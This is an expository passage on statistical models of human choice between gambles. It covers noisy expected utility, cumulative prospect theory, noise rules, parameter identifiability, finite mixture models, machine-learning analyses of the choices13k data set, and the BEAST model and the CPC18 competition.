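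The paper proves that the probability of the correct candidate approaches 1 roughly exponentially if that candidate is on the list and the person chooses in line with it more than half the time by some fixed margin. But the candidates are all ways of reweighting probabilities, with no curved value function or loss aversion, so the method covers only part of CPT. When the true preference was missing from the list, the method became almost certain of a similar one that was on it, so a probability near 1 doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

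The tests used only simulated decision-makers, who chose between investments based on the past returns of 100 large American stocks. The method gave a preliminary identification within about 100 questions, even when the simulated choices were close to random. People may find answering that many questions harder, because the paper's sample question asks for a choice between two portfolios, each described by 11 levels of loss, and the paper lists fatigue from repeated questions as a reason people's answers are noisy.

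## Repeated lottery choices in the laboratory

The maze and reaching studies had too few different choices per person to separate a bias from inconsistency. In laboratory experiments on lotteries, each person answers dozens of questions, and some experiments include the same question twice. A person with a bias towards safe options tends to give the same answer both times, while a person who chooses noisily often changes their answer.

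Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, illustrates the noise with one participant from a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee. The participant could accept or refuse a gamble with a 33% chance of winning a prize and a 67% chance of losing 5 cents. The participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those prizes, the share of acceptances rose smoothly. The gamble breaks even on average at a prize of about 10 cents.

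In eight later experiments that Stott lists, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 12% and 33% of the time. If someone picks their preferred option with probability P on each occasion, the two answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P). If every question is equally hard, a reversal rate of 25% means that people pick their preferred option about 85% of the time.

### Expected utility with noise, person by person

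Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then repeated the questions 7 to 10 days later. On average, people changed about a quarter of their answers. Some changed none, and others changed half, which is what choosing by coin toss would produce on average.

Orme and Hey fitted eleven models to each person's answers, all with normally distributed errors. Most alternatives to expected utility generalize it, as Starmer (2000) points out in a review, so they always fit at least as well. Orme and Hey used likelihood-ratio tests and AIC to judge whether the improvement justified the extra parameters.

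For about 40% of people, expected utility did as well as any of the richer models. For the rest, at least one richer model fitted significantly better, but it was unclear whether the improvement was large enough to matter. Orme and Hey suggested that researchers spend more time on the noise and less on further alternatives to expected utility.

Some of the 40% may distort probabilities slightly, which a longer experiment would have detected, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people maximise expected utility. One extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least 1.92 to pass a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level. If a richer model raises the typical probability of a person's actual choices from 66% to 67%, the log-likelihood rises by 1.5 over 100 choices, which is too little to pass, and by 3.0 over 200 choices, which is enough.

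### Majorities for the lower expected reward

Stott asked 96 people at the University of Warwick to make 90 choices between gambles with prizes of up to £40,000 and no losses. At the end, a computer picked one question at random and played the gamble the person had chosen, with the prizes scaled down so that £40,000 became £5.

The manuscript lists every question with the share of people who chose each gamble, so the noisy-rational model is easy to check. The gambles' expected rewards differ in 85 of the 90 questions, and in 61 of those 85 most people chose the gamble with the lower expected reward. For example, 67% preferred a 90% chance of £5,000 and a 10% chance of £40,000, worth £8,500 on average, to a 60% chance of £40,000, worth £24,000. Over all 90 questions, the gambles people chose had an expected reward about £440 lower than random picks would have had. The best θ for the pooled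 answers is therefore 0, so the noisy-rational model gives each gamble a 50% chance of being chosen in every question.

The model wouldn't do this badly on every set of lotteries. Stott chose questions that would divide people over ones where nearly everyone would agree.

A curved utility of money could explain many of these majorities, but it can't explain the answers to three of the questions taken together:

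| Chance of £2,500 | Chance of £5,000 | Share choosing the £2,500 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% |

The chances in each row are a fixed fraction of those in the first row, so a person with any given utility curve ranks the two gambles the same way in all three rows. With softmax noise, a person who takes the £2,500 gamble with probability x in the last row takes it with probability x³ / (x³ + (1 − x)³) in the first, which is at most 4/3 of x. If 32% of a group take it in the last row, at most 43% can take it in the first, however much people differ in their utility curves and θ. The observed share was 75%, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about five percentage points with 96 people.

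Cumulative prospect theory can produce the reversal. With γ = 0.61 and α = 0.32, it ranks the £2,500 gamble first in the top two rows and the £5,000 gamble first in the last row. With the 1992 value of α = 0.88, it ranks the £5,000 gamble first in every row, so there is no reversal.

### Which version of CPT fits best

Stott set out to compare versions of CPT. Eight value functions, eight weighting curves and four noise rules gave 256 combinations. Stott fitted each combination to each person separately and ranked them by AIC from 1 (best) to 256 (worst).

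The best-performing version combined a power value function, softmax noise and the Prelec weighting curve from the reaching study, with the curve's height parameter b fixed at 1. Its average rank was 48.9, and six other versions were statistically indistinguishable from it. The linear value function did worst, with an average rank of 191 across its versions. Versions with undistorted probabilities had an average rank of 148, worse than the midpoint of 128.5.

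Even so, the median person's weighting curve was almost straight. The median γ for the 1992 curve was 0.96, too close to 1 to explain the reversal in the three questions above. People may differ widely around the median, and three questions out of 90 have little influence on each fit.

Stott judged the fits by the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to people's actual choices. The median was 66%. Stott compared this with the share of answers that people had repeated in earlier studies, which was about 75%.

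That target is too high. If people reverse 25% of their answers and every question is equally hard, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would reach only 66%. If people chose at random on half the questions and were completely predictable on the other half, it would reach 71%. If Stott's participants were about as consistent as those in earlier studies, the typical fit was therefore close to the limit set by noise. Stott asked each question only once, so nobody can check their consistency directly.

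### Four kinds of noise

Softmax noise depends only on differences in value, so a $1 advantage has the same effect on the odds of choosing the larger amount whether the choice is between $10 and $11 or between $1,000 and $1,001. Three alternatives to softmax noise make different assumptions.

Noise can vary with the problem. Under the ratio rule, which Stott traces to Luce, the probability of choosing a over b is

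P(a) = V(a)^θ / (V(a)^θ + V(b)^θ)

This rule applies a softmax to the logarithm of value. A 10% advantage in value then has the same effect on choice probabilities at any scale, but the rule works only for positive values.

In a random preference model, a person draws a utility curve from some distribution at each choice and then follows it without error. Someone who usually dislikes risk will sometimes draw a curve that favours the riskier lottery, and so choose it.

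In a model with occasional slips, a person has fixed preferences but presses the wrong button with a small probability ε, which is the same for close calls and obvious choices.

The table shows what each rule implies for one person who maximises expected utility in the three £2,500/£5,000 questions, together with Stott's results:

| Noise rule | Predicted chance of taking £2,500 as the probabilities shrink | Average rank in Stott's comparison |
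|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Moves towards 50% without crossing it | 117 |
| Ratio rule | Stays the same | 107 |
| Random preferences | Stays the same | Not tested |
| Occasional slips | Stays the same | 169 |

Expected utility cannot explain the fall from 75% to 32% under any of these noise rules. But in other data, the choice of noise rule can determine which theory fits best.

Suppose theory A correctly predicts 60 obvious choices and gets 20 of 40 close calls wrong, while theory B treats all 100 choices as equally obvious and gets 15 wrong. Under the slip model only the number of errors matters, so B fits better, with a log-likelihood of −42.3 against −50.0 for A. Under softmax, A can assign a probability of 50% to the observed choice in each close call and nearly 100% in each obvious one. This raises its log-likelihood to about −27.7, while B's stays at −42.3, so A fits better.

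An even simpler method counts the answers that agree with each theory. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected that it ignores any pattern in the answers that disagree. Their maximum-likelihood method uses those answers too. Stott credits their paper with helping to introduce the slip model to research on risky choice.

In several experiments, people reversed their answers to some questions much more often than to others, which contradicts a constant slip rate. Stott also reports that Carbone (1997) rejected the slip model when the underlying theory was expected utility, but that Carbone and Hey (2000) found it did better than normally distributed errors when the theory was CPT.

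Stott's rankings show a similar interaction. With the one-parameter Prelec curve and softmax noise, the power value function had a better average rank than the logarithmic one (48.9 versus 56.7). With the ratio rule, the logarithmic function ranked slightly better (53.3 versus 55.1). A researcher therefore has to choose a noise model before inferring the shape of people's value function.

Softmax can predict too many mistakes in obvious choices. At θ = 0.1 per dollar, it predicts that someone offered $100 or $99 will take the $99 about 48% of the time. Random-preference models predict that this never happens. People do make such mistakes occasionally, which is a reason to combine noise rules.

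In 2002, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden added slips to a model with normally distributed errors, and the combination fitted better than either part alone. According to Stott, the estimated share of answers reversed by slips fell from about 11% at the start of the experiment to 1.4% at the end. The participants seem to have learned the task, so a constant noise level would have described their choices inaccurately.

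### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Softmax also makes it difficult to interpret the curvature of utility as an attitude to risk. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that, under softmax, greater risk aversion can raise the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option.

Take a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or $10. A common utility function is

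u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

with u(x) = ln x at r = 1. A higher r means more risk aversion. The table shows the sure amount that each person would value the same as the gamble and three predictions of how often they would gamble:

| r | Value of the gamble | Softmax, θ = 10 | Softmax with rescaled utility, θ = 10 | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $43 | 99% | 59% | 61% |
| 1 | $32 | 9% | 26% | 23% |
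| 2 | $18 | 43% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | $14 | 49% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Ordinary softmax predicts that the person who values the gamble at $18 will take it almost five times as often as the person who values it at $32, because a higher r flattens the utility curve at these amounts. The sure $40 has an advantage of 0.235 units of utility at r = 1 but only 0.030 at r = 2. Since θ stays the same, the smaller difference moves the predicted choice probabilities closer to 50%.

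The same choice share can then have two very different explanations. An r of about 0.65 also predicts that the person gambles 43% of the time, but that person values the gamble at almost exactly $40 and is close to indifferent.

The last two columns avoid the problem. The rescaled version divides the utility difference by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, $100 and $10, before applying the softmax. The random-preference version draws r from a normal distribution with mean equal to the value in the first column and a standard deviation of 0.5. The person gambles whenever the draw is below about 0.64, so raising the average r always makes gambling less likely.

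The risk-aware model's power value function has the same flaw. In the earlier choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, with undistorted probabilities and θ = 1, the model predicts a 73% share for the $100 at α = 0.6 but only 57% at α = 0.1, even though the lower α means stronger risk aversion. Estimating θ together with α can offset this for one person, but not when a researcher fits a single θ to a group and lets only the curvature differ between people.

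### Errors that look like distorted probabilities

With the noise rules described so far, the theory of value has to explain most of the bias. In *Stochastic Expected Utility Theory* (2007), Blavatskyy proposed that errors can themselves cause the bias. In his model, people try to calculate expected utility and make random mistakes, but they never value a gamble above its best outcome or below its worst.

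In a simplified version, suppose a person's utility is linear in money and they value a 5% chance of $100 at $5 plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $20. If the valuation is below zero or above $100, the person draws again until it is within those limits. There is much more room for error above $5 than below it, so the median valuation is about $15.50 and the person will usually prefer the gamble to a sure $10. For a 95% chance of $100, the errors mostly lower the valuation, and the median is about $84.50.

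These values are close to the $14 and $78 that Tversky and Kahneman's median student gave, although this person doesn't distort probabilities. An ordinary softmax can't produce such values, because its errors are symmetric and it always predicts an even split when the sure amount equals the expected reward.

Blavatskyy reported that the full theory can explain the fourfold pattern and Allais's reversals, and that it fitted data from ten experiments at least as well as CPT. If so, part of the evidence for probability weighting may instead reflect how people's errors are distributed.

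Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish errors from overweighting of small probabilities. The simplified person takes the 5% chance of $100 over a sure $10 about 67% of the time, so if asked twice, they would give different answers 44% of the time. Someone who consistently overweights small probabilities could give the same answer every time. If the people with the strongest taste for long shots were also the most consistent, errors would be a poor explanation.

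The simplified version is also hard to fit to the three £2,500/£5,000 questions. Suppose the utility of £2,500 is 80% of that of £5,000, and the standard deviation of the error is a fifth of each gamble's utility range. The predicted shares for the £2,500 gamble are then 59% in the first question and 52% in the last. More curvature raises both shares, so with errors of this size no utility curve gives 75% in the first and 32% in the last. Blavatskyy's full model might fit better.

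Errors of this kind don't explain loss aversion either. If utility is linear in money, an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 is worth $25, exactly halfway between the two outcomes, and the errors push equally in both directions. If most people refuse the gamble, something else must explain it, such as a utility curve that is steeper for losses.

More recent evidence gives some support to Blavatskyy's side. Quah (2025) reports an experiment that tested each person's choices against all the axioms of expected utility, without assuming a particular utility curve. Allais's reversals violate one of these axioms, independence, under which adding the same third possibility to two gambles shouldn't change their ranking. For the vast majority of people, violations of independence were small compared with violations of the more basic requirements that preferences form a consistent ranking and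 that people prefer better chances of better prizes.

CPT keeps the basic requirements and relaxes only independence, so a weighting curve can account for only the smaller part of the mismatch between expected utility and these people's choices. The larger part could be noise or a pattern that neither theory explains.

### Two types of people

Another way to compare the models is to let different people follow different ones. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) did this in *Risk and Rationality* with two Swiss data sets and one Chinese one, covering many real gains and losses. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types of people, and estimated each type's parameters together with its share of the population.

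If a share s of people belong to type 1, the probability of everything that person i did is

Lᵢ = s × L₁(i) + (1 − s) × L₂(i)

where L₁(i) and L₂(i) are the probabilities of that person's answers under each type's parameters. The fitting procedure chooses s and both sets of parameters to maximise the product over all people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that person i belongs to type 1 is then s × L₁(i) / Lᵢ.

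Bruhin and colleagues found two main types of people in all three data sets. Roughly 80% of people distorted probabilities to varying degrees, in line with prospect theory. The other 20% weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved much as if they maximised expected reward. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type with a probability close to 1.

Small differences in how well each type explains single answers can add up to such clear assignments. Suppose both types are equally common and each of a person's answers is 1.2 times as likely under one type as under the other. The odds in favour of the first type are about 6 to 1 after 10 answers and almost 1,500 to 1 after 40. The assignments show that the data can separate these two types, but not that either type's model is correct, since both could miss a pattern that people share.

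Bruhin and colleagues' 20% and Orme and Hey's 40% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Orme and Hey's group includes people with a curved utility of money and people whose distortions were too small to detect with 100 questions. Bruhin and colleagues pooled information across everyone in a type, which makes small distortions easier to detect, and their 20% came close to maximising expected reward itself.

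With the mixture model, we can predict a stranger's choices by averaging the two types' predictions, with weights of about 20% and 80%. Bruhin and colleagues recommend a mix of theories for applied work. A mixture also avoids the pooling problem described earlier, in which two groups with opposite habits look like one group choosing at random.

### Parameters that offset each other

Many choices per person don't guarantee good estimates of the CPT parameters. The published values of α for gains that Stott collected range from 0.21 to 0.89, and Stott's own median estimate was 0.19. Some of this spread may come from real differences between groups or from the size of the prizes, but some probably arises because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

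The height of the weighting curve and the curvature of the value function are one such pair. With the Prelec curve w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a), a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing is worth a sure

x × exp(−(b/α)(−ln p)^a)

How a person ranks gambles with a single prize depends on α and b only through the ratio b/α. At a = 1, a person with α = 0.8 and b = 1 values a 50% chance of £100 at £42, and so does a person with α = 0.4 and b = 0.5. These two people value gambles with two prizes differently. For example, the first values an even chance of £100 or £50 at £74, and the second values it at £83. In 60 of Stott's 90 questions, at least one of the gambles had two prizes.

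This offset probably explains another of Stott's results. With a good value function, fixing b at 1 improved the AIC rank, because b mostly duplicated α. With a linear or quadratic value function, leaving b free worked better, because b could make up for the missing curvature.

Researchers check for such problems with a parameter recovery study. They simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. If the estimates are far off even though the model is right, the same experiment can't measure those parameters in real people.

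In a study of this kind, *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011), Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers found that CPT can produce loss aversion even when λ = 1. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, winning $100 adds 25 units of value and losing $100 takes away 63, so the loss weighs 2.5 times as much as the gain. The ratio is 1 for $1 and about 4 for $1,000. It also depends on the currency unit, and rises to 6.3 if the $100 is counted in cents. An estimate of λ therefore has no clear meaning when α and β differ, and a common solution is to set them equal.

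The paper's main recommendation is hierarchical fitting, the remedy for scarce data mentioned earlier for the reaching task. Suppose α has a group mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one person's choices alone give an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3. The hierarchical estimate for that person is 0.75. If the standard error were only 0.05, it would be 0.40, because the person's own choices would count for more.

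This prevents many of the extreme values that separate fits produce when data are scarce. But it can't separate two parameters that have exactly the same effect on every choice. The estimates of those parameters depend on the prior assumptions, and the researcher needs different gambles or a different model to separate them.

The February 2026 study *Mind the (DH) Gap!* instead used the version described earlier, with separate values of θ for gains and losses in place of λ. This removed the exact offset between λ and θ, but the estimates were still very uncertain.

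The 360 participants each answered six questions from a set built on only three pairs of gambles. Some questions stated the probabilities, and others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. If the answers were spread evenly over the set, each version of a question received about 20 answers. For the questions with stated probabilities, the 95% interval was 0.32 to 3.59 for the value-function exponent and 0.01 to 2.21 for γ. Both intervals include values that imply strong distortion and values that imply none.

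The θ for losses was 0.01, the lowest value allowed, compared with 96 for gains. The study uses the ratio of the two, about 0.0001, as a substitute for loss aversion. The ratio is more likely to be this low because the model captured no pattern in the loss choices than because people hardly mind losing money.

The assumption of constant noise makes this worse. One pair of gambles had stakes of $3,500 and $5,000, while the other two had stakes of $96 and $100, and $4 and $7. Each θ applies to all three pairs. If the model scaled all payoffs by the largest, $5,000, its best fit predicts that 36% of people take the risky option in the large-gain question and almost exactly 50% do in the other five, so one question out of six effectively had to determine most of the parameters.

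The payoff histories gave much narrower intervals, 0.78 to 1.19 for the exponent and 0.79 to 1.77 for γ. Both values of θ were about 7. The study drew several histories from each gamble, each with slightly different frequencies, so people faced 48 distinct questions instead of six.

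## The choices13k gambles

Stott's 90 questions covered only a small part of the gambles a person could face, and Stott had chosen them so that people would answer differently. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) instead used thousands of randomly generated gambles. They also had a computer search for the best version of each theory, whereas earlier researchers had compared a few curves proposed in advance.

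### The data

The choices13k data set contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that the pairs are a random sample from a larger computer-generated collection, and that an average of 16 people judged each pair. The 14,711 participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and made their choices in blocks of five.

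*SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models simulate human answers, includes one of the problems. The table adds the value of each gamble under the two main models, with the 1992 parameters for cumulative prospect theory (CPT):

| | Outcomes | Expected reward | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 95% chance of winning $26, 5% chance of losing $1 | $24.65 | 13.7 |
| Machine B | 95% chance of $21, 5% chance of $23 | $21.10 | 14.7 |

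The noisy-rational model ranks A first and CPT ranks B first, so the share of people choosing each machine is informative.

The payment rule makes the choices about losses harder to interpret. Participants received 10% of a reward as a bonus, and a negative reward gave them a bonus of zero. An even chance of winning $20 or losing $30 has an expected reward of −$5, but its expected bonus is $1. Someone who prefers it to a sure $0 looks irrational or risk-seeking under either model, but they may have understood the payment rule and chosen the option with the higher expected bonus.

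Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those with hidden probabilities and those in which people didn't see the results of their choices. Seeing the results could itself affect the answers, and neither main model allows for this. For example, a 5% outcome fails to appear in five draws 77% of the time, so people who rely on what they have just seen will give it too little weight.

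### Fitting by gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it can take almost any shape. For expected utility with noise, Peterson and colleagues kept the softmax and the ordinary averaging over probabilities, but replaced the utility curve with a small network. For prospect theory, they did the same with the weighting curve. The fitting procedure, gradient descent, works as follows:

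1. Start with arbitrary weights and predict the share of people choosing each gamble.
2. Measure the error against the observed shares.
3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

The noisy-rational model shows one step of this, since it has only one number to adjust. Suppose 70% of people chose machine A. At θ = 0.1 per dollar, the model predicts 58.8%. The slope of the squared error with respect to θ is

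2 × (0.588 − 0.70) × 0.588 × 0.412 × 3.55 = −0.193

The slope is negative, so a higher θ would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.119 and the prediction to 60.4%.

The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others, repeating this 50 times and averaging the results. The test problems were new gambles, so memorising the training data did not help a flexible model.

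The learned utility curve looked much like the curves economists had proposed, with each extra dollar adding less value and losses affecting value differently from gains. It predicted better than any classic curve, even with only a quarter of the data. The learned weighting curve also predicted better than the classic ones. It overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than applications of prospect theory usually find.

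Peterson and colleagues report how often four of the models predicted the majority's choice:

| Model | What the networks learn | Correct majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility curve and one weighting curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each curve, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

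Probability weighting therefore corrects the predicted majority in about 9 problems per 1,000, and removing the remaining restrictions corrects it in another 25.

CPT did slightly worse than the original prospect theory on the full data, but better when the training set was as small as those in earlier experiments. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every reward level and a better chance of reaching some. CPT never ranks a gamble below one that it dominates, whereas the original theory can, a flaw that cumulative weights were meant to correct. Some people do choose dominated gambles, so this flaw may help the original theory predict their choices.

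### How far expected reward gets

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* applied a different search to the same data. A program, with suggestions from a language model, built formulas out of simple operations and kept those with the best balance of fit and length. Five of them show how much each idea adds on the test problems:

| Formula | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Correct majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
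| Random choice | 0.0488 | 0.6931 | 50.4% |
| Expected reward | 0.0256 | 0.6457 | 77.2% |
| Expected utility | 0.0221 | 0.6385 | 81.3% |
| Prospect theory | 0.0200 | 0.6338 | 82.4% |
| Prospect-type values, compared asymmetrically | 0.0190 | 0.6312 | 81.1% |

(Cross-entropy is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a difference between two rows is also the difference in their KL divergence.)

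The best formula has a lower squared error than random choice, and expected reward alone achieves 78% of that reduction. Curved utility adds 12%, probability weighting 7%, and the asymmetric comparison 3%. The noisy-rational model does far better here than on Stott's questions, where the best θ was 0. Randomly generated gambles often differ a lot in expected reward, and when they do, most people choose the one with the higher expected reward. How well the model does therefore depends heavily on which gambles the researcher asks about.

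Each of these formulas has separate parameters for the two gambles, so none is a pure version of its theory. The data set's description, *choices13k*, notes that gamble A could have only two outcomes, while gamble B could have more. The separate parameters may therefore reflect how people reacted to the number of outcomes as well as to their value. The prospect-theory formula also weights each probability separately and has no loss-aversion parameter.

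Some of the remaining error is sampling noise. With 16 people per problem, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have a squared error of about 0.013 if each person gave the same answer all five times, or about 0.003 if the five answers were independent. The true figure is probably in between. Prospect theory is therefore much closer to a perfect model than its score of 0.0200 suggests, though it is unlikely to match one.

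### When squared error and KL disagree

Squared error and KL divergence both favour the true probabilities if a model can reach them. They can disagree about models that are wrong, because KL penalises a given error more when the prediction is close to 0% or 100%. In this example, 60% of people chose the first option in one problem and 98% chose it in another:

| | Prediction for the 60% problem | Prediction for the 98% problem | Mean squared error | Mean KL |
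|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 98% | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| Model Y | 60% | 90% | 0.0032 | 0.026 |

Model Y has the lower squared error, but model X has the lower KL divergence. A designer who cares about rare choices, such as running a light that nearly every driver stops for, would have reason to prefer KL divergence. Someone who wants to predict market shares to within a few points might prefer squared error.

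On choices13k, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Cross-entropy and squared error rank the five formulas in the same order, and each drop in cross-entropy is roughly twice the drop in squared error. This ratio is expected when most shares are moderate, because KL is close to 2(q − P)² when both the observed share q and the prediction P are near 50%. The percentage of correct majorities gives a different order. The last formula has the lowest cross-entropy and squared error, but it predicts fewer majorities correctly than prospect theory does because its predictions fall on the wrong side of 50% more often.

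KL and squared error also have different slopes during fitting. If the expected rewards differ by d, the slope with respect to θ is (P − q) × d for KL and 2(P − q) × P(1 − P) × d for squared error. When the model predicts P = 99% and the observed share is q = 50%, the squared-error slope is about 50 times smaller. Gradient descent on squared error can therefore be slow to correct a confident mistake. Squared error also lacks the log-likelihood's guarantee of a single best θ.

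### Values that depend on the other gamble

The biggest improvement in the study by Peterson and colleagues came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. The noisy-rational model and CPT both exclude this, because they calculate each gamble's value separately.

This assumption is testable. If a person chooses A over B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 80% of the time, it predicts that they will choose A over C with odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. No utility curve, weighting curve or θ can change that prediction for a single person. A context-dependent model could predict 70%, or even a preference for C.

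Peterson and colleagues varied the information they gave their networks to find which kind of context matters. The networks improved only a little when the utility of an outcome could depend on the other outcomes of the same gamble, but they improved a lot when it could depend on the outcomes of both gambles. Adding the probabilities of both gambles brought a small further gain.

The mixture of theories makes this readable. It contains two utility curves, one symmetric around zero and one with loss aversion, and two probability weighting curves, one straight and one that overweights low probabilities. Networks that take both gambles as input set the weight on each curve. Suppose the symmetric curve values a $10 loss at −10 and the loss-averse curve values it at −20. In a problem where the symmetric curve gets 70% of the weight, the loss counts as −13, and where it gets 30%, the loss counts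 as −17. A single λ cannot describe this, because the value of the same loss changes from problem to problem.

The largest outcome, the smallest outcome and the spread of outcomes best predicted which utility curve the model used. The smallest outcome and the number of losses best predicted which weighting curve it used. The model predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unrestricted network did, and it needed less data.

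The model also treats dominated gambles separately. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, it skips the value calculation and predicts a fixed share of choices for the better gamble. Softmax, which depends only on the difference in value, can predict too many mistakes in such obvious choices.

These results point to a failure that the noisy-rational and risk-aware models share. Changing the curves in CPT can correct some errors of the noisy-rational model, but it keeps the assumption that people value each gamble on its own and that the difficulty of a choice depends only on the difference in value. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other well-known theories, including several with some form of context dependence, and none beat prospect theory on their data, so adding just any interaction between the gambles isn't enough.

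The mixture's advantage is smaller for individual people. Peterson and colleagues fitted each model to some of a participant's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The average squared error was 0.058 for the mixture and 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

### Noisier choices online

In 2024, other researchers checked whether models fitted to choices13k also describe people in a laboratory. They used data from a 2015 prediction competition, in which students at two Israeli universities answered 150 problems of the same general kind. Each model predicted the data set it was fitted to much better than the other data set. A network fitted to the laboratory data had a squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems but 0.0277 on choices13k.

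The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of participants chose the dominant gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, between 62% and 97% did. The online shares were generally closer to 50%, which suggested extra noise.

The researchers therefore started from the laboratory network's prediction p and added two kinds of noise. Some online participants guess, and the rest choose like the students but less consistently:

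P = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × p^0.62 / (p^0.62 + (1 − p)^0.62)

The formula multiplies the log-odds of the non-guessers by 0.62, which in a softmax is the same as reducing θ by 38%. It changes the predictions like this:

| Predicted share in the laboratory | Predicted share online |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 100% | 86% |

With only these two fitted numbers, the squared error on choices13k fell from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap to networks trained on that data set. The same noise made predictions of the laboratory choices worse.

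The estimate that 28% of people guessed shouldn't be taken literally. The data contain only shares, so they can't distinguish a group that always guesses from a larger group that sometimes guesses. The students also earned far more from the task than the online participants, who received 75 cents plus the bonus, so low stakes could have made all the online participants less careful. Noise also doesn't explain the entire difference between the data sets.

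But the finding weakens the case against CPT. As the difference in value grows, a softmax predicts that the share of people choosing the better gamble will rise towards 100%, but if 28% of people guess, that share will not go much above 86%. The unrestricted network can learn this ceiling from the data, and the mixture of theories can learn it for dominated gambles. CPT with an ordinary softmax has no parameter for it. Part of the gap between CPT and the best predictors may therefore come from describing noise poorly rather than value. Adding a guessing rate to CPT would have been a simple way to measure that part.

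Peterson and colleagues repeated their main comparison on 1,000 problems with new participants and got similar results. But they recruited those participants online too, so the repetition doesn't rule out this explanation.

The benefit of a more complex theory also varies between experiments. *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) compared 16 influential models on a separate data set and found that simple expected utility was very hard to beat at predicting aggregate choices between described gambles. It also found that models of such choices predicted poorly even when the same participants returned for another session.

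### Combining a behavioural theory with machine learning

A large data set is one way to find patterns that CPT misses. Another is to start from a better theory. BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools", is a model that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. It simulates thousands of people, each of whom chooses in three steps:

1. Estimate the difference in expected reward between the gambles.
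2. Imagine a few outcomes of each gamble and add the average difference between them.
3. Add random noise and choose the gamble that comes out ahead.

The bias comes from the second step, because the simulated people imagine outcomes in four ways. They may follow the actual chances, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only the worst outcome, or consider only whether the result is a gain or a loss. In the earlier example, expected reward favours machine A by $3.55, but treating the outcomes as equally likely favours B by $9.50, and comparing the worst outcomes favours B by $22. Simulated people who imagine outcomes in either of the two ways that favour B will tend to choose it, even without a weighting curve.

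*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared BEAST with CPT on 48 problems that neither model had been fitted to. BEAST had a squared error of 0.0100, CPT with noise had 0.0198, and CPT without noise had 0.1406. Adding noise to CPT therefore reduced the error far more than switching from noisy CPT to BEAST did. The researchers had fitted BEAST to more data, including choices after feedback, which may have given it a small advantage.

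They also expressed each model's score as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. A model is most useful when such observations are expensive. The equivalent number was 15 for BEAST and 7 for CPT with noise.

The researchers made this comparison after the CPC18 competition, using part of its data. Entrants had to predict the choices in 60 new problems. The winning entry used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Its inputs included BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on the theory behind BEAST. The winning entry was worth 23.7 observations, and the best entry without machine learning, a variant of BEAST, was worth 22.7. The difference was not significant. The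 only entry without any behavioural theory was worth 15.2 observations and came 16th out of 20.

With only 210 training problems, it isn't surprising that theory helped. On choices13k, neural networks overtook BEAST as the training set grew, which suggested that the advantage would disappear with more data. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the later journal version of the competition paper. They report that the combined model, now called BEAST-GB, predicted two large data sets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models.

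The two findings are compatible. BEAST alone makes errors that more data can't fix, but gradient boosting can correct those errors while keeping what BEAST gets right. In CPC18, the winner's predictions still had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's.

Plonsky and colleagues also found that BEAST-GB predicted choices in new experimental settings better than the behaviour observed in another setting did. This matters because laboratory and online participants differ. A network trained only on choices13k cannot separate stable tendencies from the noise of one group, whereas a theory developed on other data gives some indication of which patterns are likely to recur.

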